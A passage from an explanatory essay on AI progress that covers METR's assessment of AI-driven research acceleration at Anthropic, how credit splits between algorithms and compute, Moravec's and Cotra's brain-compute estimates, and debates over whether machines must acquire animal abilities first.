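Outsiders have to infer most of what they know about the split between algorithms and computation from published models. Some evidence from inside the companies was available in late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

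METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

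This is evidence against the simple view that better methods merely follow the growth of training compute, but it has some large gaps. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The public estimate of the speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, and progress may be slower on messier work.

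If capability is growing twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If compute used to supply half of the growth in capability and better methods the other half, methods must now supply three times as much as before to double the total. If compute used to supply a third, methods must supply two and a half times as much. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra estimates that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

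Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Compute used for experiments doesn't count as training compute for the final model, so METR's finding doesn't rule out that it contributed to the progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computers. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, so quadrupling labour alone speeds up progress 2.1-fold, while quadrupling both speeds it up fourfold. He calculates that counting the likely growth in experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

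By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research from start to finish. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

The two companies may really differ, or they may have measured different things. Both assessed whether progress has sped up, not how much of the progress so far came from compute. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout, so its models could keep benefiting from scale-dependent methods.

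### Why there may be no single percentage

The shares of progress that depended on compute and on algorithms can add up to more than 100%, because each factor multiplies the effect of the other. Suppose that compute rises a thousandfold and a new method makes any amount of compute 10 times as effective. *Effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by this gain, then rises ten-thousandfold. It would be 90% lower without the new method and 99.9% lower without the extra compute. These figures add up to almost 190%, rather than the 100% that people usually assume.

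Logarithms let us divide the credit as long as the method's gain is constant. Compute supplied three of the four tenfold increases and the method one, so compute's share is 75%. The same calculation gives compute about 62% for a ten-million-fold rise in compute and the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues.

When the gain from algorithms depends on scale, the split between algorithms and compute depends on which change is counted first. Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain at about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Going from an LSTM trained with the smaller amount of compute to a modern Transformer trained with the larger amount raises effective compute, measured as what an LSTM would need, by 9.6 orders of magnitude.

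| Order of the changes | Steps from better methods | Steps from more compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods first, then more compute | 1.3 | 8.3 | 87% |
| More compute first, then better methods | 3.5 | 6.1 | 63% |

The 2.2 steps that move between the columns required both changes, and the data don't show how much each contributed. Splitting them equally would give 75%, but only by convention. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats effective compute as a single number because doing so is useful, and acknowledges that this ignores scale dependence. That seems reasonable for rough forecasts.

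The dispute over Anthropic has the same structure. If the company bought more computers for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, the resulting progress needed both the AI and the computers. Whether AI's share is 80% or below 50% depends partly on whether the gains from those extra computers count as AI's contribution.

According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would have needed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match a modern Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, and companies now train models with more than 4 × 10^25. Moravec's brute-force route might therefore have eventually reached the same performance with an older design and about 3,000 times the computation. In practice it would have been harder than the FLOP count suggests, because an LSTM has to process a passage one token after another, while the chips that made large training runs affordable get their speed from doing many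 calculations at once.

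## Comparing machines with animals by computing power

It is mostly too late to find out how small versions of successful methods would have done on the computers of 1970, but animals offer a rough substitute. Nervous systems are a method that works at human size, and insects and fish have small versions. A machine with an insect's computing power could easily fail at a task that insects also fail at, however good its method was. If the machine fails at a task that insects can do, the failure needs an explanation other than a lack of computing power.

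In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Hans Moravec defended the robots of the 1990s by comparing them with animals. The commercial robots he described had about 10 MIPS (million instructions per second), and he thought they did about as well on simple tasks as an animal with that much computing power. They found their way by a few chosen landmarks and got lost when somebody moved a bar code or blocked a corridor. Ants have the same trouble when their scent trail breaks, and moths mistake streetlights for the moon.

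To make the argument, he needed a way to convert nervous tissue into computer speed.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec took his conversion rate from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and programs for robot vision do similar work. The calculation in Moravec's 1998 paper has four steps:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals edges or motion in its own small patch of the image.
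- The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about ten million detections a second.
- An efficient program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it takes about 100 million MIPS to match the brain.

Moravec could support the first three steps with biology and with his own experience of writing vision programs. (His 1976 estimate for vision also started from the optic nerve.) The last step is much weaker because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing per cubic millimetre as the retina.

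Counting neurons gives a different answer: the brain would be equivalent to only 1 million MIPS, because by Moravec's figures it has 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the retina's 100 million. His own neuron-based estimate from the 1980s was 10 million MIPS, which implies that he then thought the brain had 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. His essay *The Universal Robot* equates that estimate to ten thousand Cray supercomputers. Moravec later explained that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

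Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, objected to the switch in the same 1998 exchange as Hanson. He thought that differences in structure made volume a bad guide, and that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, might not represent the brain at all. By his neuron counts, Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too large, although he wrote "too small". He also tried a third method, counting the signals that pass between small groups of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS.

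Moravec replied that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two half its size, with the same food and material, so it should have maximised computation per unit of volume. A large neuron with thousands of connections may do the work of dozens of small ones. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the retina is typical, and Moravec admitted that it isn't. He also admitted that his figure could be too high or too low. Altogether, the estimates range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS.

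Moravec offered computer chess as a check. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and played about as well as Garry Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The figure from the 1980s would have implied an efficiency of about a third. Nobody knows which efficiency is closer to the truth, so the check rules out very little.

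### Moravec's ranking

The same conversion rate gives a figure for any animal. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec used the figures to predict what robots would be able to do as computers improved.

| Animal | MIPS | What Moravec expected of a robot with this much power |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 | Following a few landmarks on a fixed route |
| Guppy | 1,000 | Finding its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings |
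| Lizard | 5,000 | Doing simple chores exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learning from rewards and penalties |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learning quickly by rehearsing in a simulated world |
| Human | 100 million | Matching human intellectual abilities |

He expected the lizard-level robots by about 2010, a date he had moved to 2020 by 2003.

The low end of the ranking is vague. Moravec elsewhere calls 1 MIPS "insect brainpower", but in his 1998 paper he compares a 100 MIPS self-driving vehicle to a housefly with 100,000 neurons, which works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. At that rate, an ant with 250,000 neurons would rate 250 MIPS, and a honeybee with a million neurons would rate 1,000 MIPS, the same as the guppy.

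Matching an insect is also a higher standard than it sounds. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected experiments on what bees and ants can do. In one, bees learned to add one to a number of shapes if the shapes were blue and subtract one if they were yellow. When tested on a number they had not practised with, they chose correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, researchers put sugar under a clear sheet with a string attached, and two of 110 bees worked out unaided how to pull the sugar out.

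Moravec said that if his assumption was false, people would eventually find animal skills that robots could not acquire even with enough computing power to match the animal's whole brain. In 1999, he saw no evidence of this.

### Bees against an image classifier

Moravec's comparison of robots with ants was informal. In 2021 Eleni Shor, a former intern at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a numerical comparison of bees with AI systems on the forum LessWrong, under the name guicost. Shor chose a task that both had attempted, *few-shot image classification*, in which the learner gets only a few examples of each category before classifying new images.

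The results for bees came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze and saw a picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. It then faced four pictures, each with a tube, and the tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. Over three days, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits and learned to find the identical picture. The experimenters then changed the four choices, so a bee that had just seen one landscape had to pick a different landscape. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

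The bees had done no better with identical pictures, so Shor suspected that their eyesight was limiting their performance. He estimated that they saw each picture at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

For the machine, Shor chose a neural network that Lee and colleagues had described in 2019. Given one example of each of five categories, in images of 32 by 32 pixels, it classified 72.8% of new images correctly. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% accuracy with four choices was equivalent to about 55% with five. The network was more accurate, even though Shor had picked the weakest on a list whose best models scored about 90%. But the bees probably had harder pictures, since two of their four categories were similar flowers, and Shor judged the two performances broadly comparable.

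Shor then estimated the compute for each classification. The network needed about 20 million FLOP, a figure scaled down from a larger network of similar design. The estimate for the bee took more steps:

- A bee has about a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each carries 0.3 signals a second and each signal is worth 10 FLOP, they account for 3 billion FLOP a second.
- It has about a million neurons. If it takes 10,000 FLOP a second to work out when each one fires, they account for another 10 billion.
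- About a third of the neurons are in the regions that Shor took to handle most visual processing and learning, which leaves about 4 billion FLOP a second for the task.
- A bee takes perhaps five seconds to choose, so it uses about 20 billion FLOP.

On these figures, the network used about 1,000 times less compute than the bee. The five seconds are little more than a guess, and the values for synapses and neurons came from wide ranges in Joe Carlsmith's report on the human brain. The factor of 1,000 falls to about 17 if all of Carlsmith's lowest values are used, and rises to about 90,000 with his highest. Given this uncertainty, Shor considered a factor of 1,000 small enough to count as rough parity.

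The bees needed far fewer examples. They had practised only on matching identical pictures and extended this to categories without being taught, whereas the network had trained on a large number of few-shot problems. Evolution may have given bees some useful knowledge of flowers and landscapes in advance. One reader pointed out that Shor had counted only the compute used to run the trained network, when most of the compute goes into training.

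Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious objection. The network could only classify images, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance, and could probably cope with a wider range of pictures. A specialised system should need less compute than an animal that evolved to do many things. A bee might also recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else. Shah guessed that an AI system with broad abilities might need about 20 times less compute than the human brain, rather than 1,000 times less.

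Shor had already called this probably the largest bias against the bees, and agreed that they might well manage stylised pictures. Shor defended the comparison by citing Carlsmith's guess that between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex classifies images. With similar shares for the bee and an allowance for its lower accuracy, even the lowest estimate left the network about ten times more efficient. Without the allowance for accuracy, a share of 0.3% would cut the network's advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 3. The network's apparent efficiency therefore depends mostly on how much of the bee's brain one counts.

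### Cotra's biological anchors

Shor was checking a claim from a draft report of over 200 pages that Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2020. Cotra tried to forecast AI from estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution, which she called *biological anchors*. As evidence that comparisons between AI and biology work, she mentioned that vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute.

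Cotra asked when an AI project could afford the compute to train a *transformative* model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Her method has three stages, and Epoch AI has published a guide to it.

She began by estimating how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained such a model, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six estimates of how much computation it takes to produce one. She weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it.

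| Anchor | What the training would have to match | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
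| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The *horizon* is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, the effect is clear almost at once, but for one that learns to run a company, it might take years to appear. Longer horizons require more training data and so more compute. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and its possible values range from one second to a billion seconds.

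Next she estimated how much compute people could afford. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

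Finally, Cotra compared the two for every year from 2025 to 2100. This gave a probability of about 8% that somebody could afford the training by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she gave 2050 as her median. When Shor assumed that a transformative model would need 1,000 times less compute than the brain, the median moved to about 2035, but Shor advised readers to move it only to 2045.

### Yudkowsky's objection

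Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as an imaginary argument with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything. He argued that they also use computation very differently, and that people take comparisons of computing power seriously only because they know so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

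A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A computer can do a billion steps a second, each using the result of the last. Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough programmer could use this speed to match a brain's abilities with less computation.

Yudkowsky also said that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec plotted the first of these well, but nobody had a graph of the other two. In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted a supercomputer with ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and according to Yudkowsky one appeared in 2008.

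Cotra's model does account for better methods reducing the compute needed, but Yudkowsky thought the rate it assumed was implausible. At that rate, matching GPT-2 with pre-Transformer designs would have taken only about twice the compute. Later evidence supports him on this point, since the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained needed nearly eight times as much compute as Transformers, even at a very small size.

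Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec argues that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should soon work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that, by this reasoning, supercomputers in 1988, when this part of the dialogue is set, should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. This comparison is close to the test that Moravec proposed in 1999, but it is weak evidence for 1988 because hardly anyone could use a supercomputer to control a robot then. It also doesn't count against Cotra's report, which tried to estimate the computing power needed for training separately from the computing power needed to run a brain.

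The 20-watt comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a computer's energy use is almost no guide to its abilities. Compute is a better guide, since adding more has repeatedly improved neural networks of a given design. But it doesn't follow that a neural network and a brain with equal compute will be equally able.

### The review of 2026

Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He thought she had been right about most of the difficult things, including that AI would improve mainly through more compute, that it would do so fairly smoothly, and that it made sense to measure better methods by how much compute they saved. But he judged her date for human-level AI about twenty years too late. By 2026, most informed forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

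To find out what had gone wrong, he used John Crox's 2025 comparison of newer data with a later version of Cotra's model. The model projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

By the newer data, roughly three quarters of the shortfall, counted in doublings, came from Cotra underestimating how fast methods improve. She assumed about 30% a year, but the data showed 200%, or a tripling each year. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were fairly close, but she didn't account for companies also training for longer.

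Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a well-known network from 2012 halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she thought researchers would improve more slowly on a broad ability that they could not yet measure. Later work suggested instead that methods improve fastest on the hardest tasks, where easy gains are still available. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

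The choice of anchors mattered little, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changed the result, though he admitted this might have been luck. When Crox put the newer growth rates into the later model, it gave a date of 2030.

Cotra's original model used single fixed numbers for important inputs, such as how quickly compute gets cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that this made her forecast overconfident. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect. The rate of 200% is also very uncertain, since published estimates of progress in methods differ widely.

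Alexander also had to judge her forecast against other forecasts, because nobody knows the true date when AI will have changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It has not done so yet, and if progress stalled, 2050 could still turn out to be close.

A critic published a reply arguing that the review should have been less kind to Cotra and kinder to Yudkowsky. Rough estimates work when each input is wrong by a small factor. If five inputs are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five. But averaging does not help if one input has nothing to do with the quantity in question, and two absurd extremes cancelling out is no reason to trust the estimates between them. The critic's example was the evolution anchor. Nematode worms account for nearly all of its computation, but what happens inside individual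 worms seems irrelevant to how people became intelligent.

The critic also thought Yudkowsky had been right about new methods. Since 2024, developers have had models reason at length before answering, which has brought large gains without a matching increase in training compute. Alexander had considered this but thought it too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. Another commenter agreed with Alexander, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, and that the training compute it saves is much less than the enormous amount developers had already added.

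Both sides can claim some support from this. Cotra's framework gives a date close to current expectations once its growth rates are corrected, but the correction uses data that nobody had in 2020. Yudkowsky was right in his general warning that people would find methods that needed less computing power than Cotra estimated.

### Ceilings, floors and dates

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the anchors. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

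The human brain sets a rough upper limit on the computation needed to run a system with human abilities. Since the brain produces those abilities with a certain amount of computation, an equally good method shouldn't need vastly more. But this limit applies to the best possible method, and people may not know of one that comes close. The total computation used by evolution sets a similar limit for training, but a less reliable one, because it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment.

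A machine with less computing power than a brain may match it at some tasks, and perhaps at all of them. A computer can add two six-digit numbers with a single operation, while a person takes a second or two to do the same sum with a brain that does perhaps 10^15 operations a second. Shor's network likewise suggests that a specialised machine can do one of an animal's tasks with far less computation than the animal uses.

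Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000, but this has a limited effect on the predicted date. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec observed in the 1990s, the date moves by about 13 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the date moves by only about four. An error in the growth rate affects the date more because it compounds, and measuring brains cannot correct it.

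The comparison is most useful for judging failures, because the gaps can be so large that rough estimates are good enough. On every estimate given here, a 1 MIPS computer of the 1980s had at most a millionth of the computing power of a human brain and a thousandth of that of a bee's brain, so its failure to see like either was very weak evidence against the method it was running. A single modern graphics chip can do more than 10^14 operations a second, about 90 times the computing power of a bee's whole brain even with Carlsmith's highest values. If a robot with such a chip cannot do what a bee does, a lack of computing speed is probably not the reason.

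## Whether animal abilities show what a machine can or will do

When a robot can't do what a bee does, people often conclude that it must be a long way from matching a cat, and even further from matching a mathematician. This assumes that machines have to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did.

### Evolution's timetable

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the best-known argument for building machines in that order. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he looked at how long each stage of evolution took. The last column below is calculated from his dates. Biologists have since revised some of them, but not by enough to matter here.

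| Event | Years ago | Share of life's history already past |
|---|---|---|
| First single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% |
| First fish | 550 million | 84% |
| First mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| First primates | 120 million | 97% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.93% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | 99.9999% |

Brooks inferred that language, problem solving and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He defined this essence as the ability to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. He therefore built complete robots that could operate in a real room, then added abilities in layers. Two of them, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars that wandered, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects. Their entire program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

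Brooks's essay *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) mocks the opposite approach with a parable. Engineers of the 1890s who dream of artificial flight spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747, then go home and start copying the seats and windows. Brooks thought researchers who started from human reasoning were making the same mistake.

Brooks also considered the objection that, since evolution sped up once animals had symbols, perhaps AI could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair reply about robots, but it has little bearing on a program that proves theorems and has no body.

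John McCarthy had found a weakness in this kind of argument fourteen years earlier. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its time "at the lower levels", perhaps on simple cells that had not yet evolved sex. Brooks's own dates support this, since 84% of the time had passed before the first fish appeared, so most of it was not spent on the kind of seeing and moving that a robot needs. But part of Brooks's argument survives, because evolution still took about 220 times as long to get from the first fish to humans as humans have existed.

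But the time an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it would be to build. If language were a simple addition to an animal that sees and moves well, many animals should have evolved it. Cats, squirrels and elephants have had the same 550 million years as we have, and none of them has language. Either language is harder than its short history suggests, or it seldom helps an animal survive.

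McCarthy also argued that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution works through small changes, each of which has to produce an animal that can survive. An engineer can build something that couldn't survive in the wild, such as a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic far better than any animal.

### Cats and squirrels

Yann LeCun prefers to compare AI with a house cat. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his calculation that a cat's brain has about 1.6 trillion connections, from about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.76 trillion parameters, in eight networks of 220 billion each. LeCun asked why such systems were not as smart as a cat if they were the same size, and answered that "we are missing something conceptually big".

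This argument is better than most that start from a failure because it tries to hold size constant. But it depends on treating a connection in the brain as equivalent to a parameter, and Language Log points out that a connection is much more complicated. Much of a cat's brain also controls its body. And a program that takes in and produces only text cannot jump onto a window ledge, so we can't judge its abilities by its failure to do so.

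LeCun's other favourite comparison, with a young child, suggests a different reason for the failure. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* puts the child's waking life at 16,000 hours, which means about 1.7 million bytes a second. Language models may lack a cat's grasp of the world because they have hardly seen it. But LeCun doesn't think more video would be enough. A system that tries to predict every pixel of the next frame produces a blur, so he wants networks that predict only the main features of a scene. He may be right, but comparing models with cats doesn't show how much of the trouble comes from missing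 experience and how much from the wrong method.

Rich Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there" (*Richard Sutton*, interview, September 2025). He called language "a small veneer on the surface". In his view, animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things, and never from examples of correct behaviour, which is how language models learn.

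Patel objected that no squirrel can make a semiconductor, and that the interesting thing is what lets people make one. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but still thought such copying was a small addition to trial and error. He seems to give language models a larger share of intelligence elsewhere, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that they represent about a quarter of it.

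Sutton and LeCun both think a general intelligence needs what animals have. That is a much more modest claim than saying that a machine which fails at an animal's task will fail at everything people find harder. Neither claims that a machine must match a cat or a squirrel before it can do mathematics. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because a program can work out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) summarises LeCun's view that getting to the level of a dog is the hardest problem in AI, harder than getting from there to human level.

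### Moravec's paradox

The stronger claim also conflicts with Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec noted that it was fairly easy to get computers to play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

His explanation starts from the same history as Brooks's. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution made animals so good at seeing and moving that people don't notice how hard this is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad at it. A clerk adding up a column of figures uses a tiny part of the brain and has to keep the rest from interfering, which is why a few cogwheels can do the job better. So a machine can beat people at arithmetic without being good at anything an animal does.

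Moravec's paradox is a reason not to rely on our own sense of what is hard, but it doesn't establish that machines will acquire the abilities people find hard before the ones people find easy. Computers could recognise faces and transcribe speech, which people find easy, years before they could do research mathematics.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, has an explanation for why language models in particular depart from the animal order. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability it must have got from evolution because it had no time to learn it. Nobody knows how to run evolution on a computer at that scale, so developers train networks to imitate text that people have put on the internet. Karpathy calls the results "ghosts", and *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) suggests that they may be to animals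 what planes are to birds.

Karpathy also calls this training a "crappy evolution", because it gives a system a starting point for further learning. Patel questioned the comparison. He argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly provide a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy agreed with much of this. He thinks that training on text gives a model both knowledge and ways of solving problems, and that the model might do better with less knowledge.

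His own career provides some evidence about the order. At OpenAI he worked on a program that was supposed to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, hardly ever earned a reward, and so had almost nothing to learn from. Developers have since trained much better programs of this kind by starting with a language model. Language came first and action second, the opposite of the order in evolution. Web pages consist largely of text, so this may not apply to a robot in a kitchen.

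The ghosts also have much more uneven abilities than animals. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, attributes this to the consequences of failure. An animal faces many different tasks, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution removes glaring weaknesses. A language model doesn't die from miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", so that weakness may remain unless its developers happen to train it on that task.

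### Mathematics and housework in 2026

In February 2024 LeCun said that cats could reason "much better than the biggest LLMs". Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Levent Alpoge and the language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Machines have made much less progress on the things a cat can do. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, LeCun said there were still no domestic robots, no fully self-driving cars, and no machine that could do what a house cat does. He made a similar point in Seoul that October, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said language models were excellent at programming and mathematics, but nobody had built a car that could drive itself everywhere, even though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

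LeCun runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he has a reason to stress what they can't do. He also sets a strict standard. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but they don't meet it because they run only in areas their operators have chosen. And the teenager has had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving before the first driving lesson. Still, the gap between the two kinds of task is real, and even Gwern Branwen, who has far more faith in scaling than LeCun, describes the robotics of 2026 as confined to the factory.

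The gap between machines' mathematical and physical abilities is large enough to refute the claim that machines must master animal abilities before they can do research mathematics. A language model's failure at a cat's tasks in 2024 was no evidence that later models would never do such mathematics, because the model was almost certain to fail whether or not its successors would prove great theorems. For the same reason, the proofs that models have since produced are weak evidence that a robot will soon be able to clear a table.

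The language models' proofs don't refute the modest claim that a general intelligence needs some of what animals have. The models had a great deal of help, because the human text they learned from already contained the concepts of modern mathematics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky in early 2025 that people took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, and had to form many new concepts to do it. He had seen nothing like this in deep learning. A machine that learned only from a camera might well have to go through something similar, and the proofs don't show whether it could.

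### When a failed test hides an ability

People who study animals have long had to deal with misleading failures. In 2011 researchers hung fruit out of reach of Kandula, a young elephant at the National Zoo in Washington, and gave him sticks. He never used them to get the fruit. When they gave him a large plastic cube instead, he pushed it under the fruit and stood on it. The researchers suggested that an elephant holding a stick in its trunk can't use the trunk properly to smell and feel for food. If they had tested him only with sticks, they would have concluded that elephants couldn't solve this sort of problem.

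Psychologists describe such cases using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction, from the 1960s, between competence and performance. *Competence* is what a system can do, and *performance* is what it does on a particular occasion. Most people know how to multiply but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. They have the competence, but their limited memory makes them perform badly.

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applied this to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a comparison is fair only if both sides work under similar limits. His main examples come from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network call a cat a dog. People don't make that mistake, but they also can't see such tiny changes. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) blurred the input to several networks, somewhat as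 the human eye does, and altered pictures to fool them. They then showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The people also made more mistakes, in the same direction as the networks.

Networks also have to choose from a fixed list of labels. A network that labels a pattern of coloured dots an armadillo has no label for something that only looks a bit like one. When Firestone and a colleague showed people such pictures and asked them to guess which label a machine had picked, the participants guessed right much more often than chance.

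Asking a language model how many r's are in "strawberry" is a similar case. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to have learned the spelling elsewhere. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that it can't count.

Fair tests are harder to design for machines than for elephants. Biologists know what an elephant uses its trunk for. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's abilities develop or what they are for, so it is hard to know whether a test measures a real ability.

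The judges can also be biased if they compare an animal or a machine with an inflated idea of what people can do, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* he applies the term to the complaint that networks need far more examples than children. A child who looks at a toy for a minute sees it from many angles and distances, and a researcher training a network would count each view as a separate picture. LeCun's figures for the four-year-old support the same point, although he uses them for a different purpose.

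Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two related mistakes in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something incidental may have caused the failure. For example, a model may give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones and still answer badly when asked which sentences are grammatical. The other mistake is to dismiss a success because the machine used a method that humans don't. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer had learned to add numbers on a clock face by converting them into sines and cosines. People don't add this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers, so it would be odd to say that the network can't add.

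### A verdict reversed by a few examples

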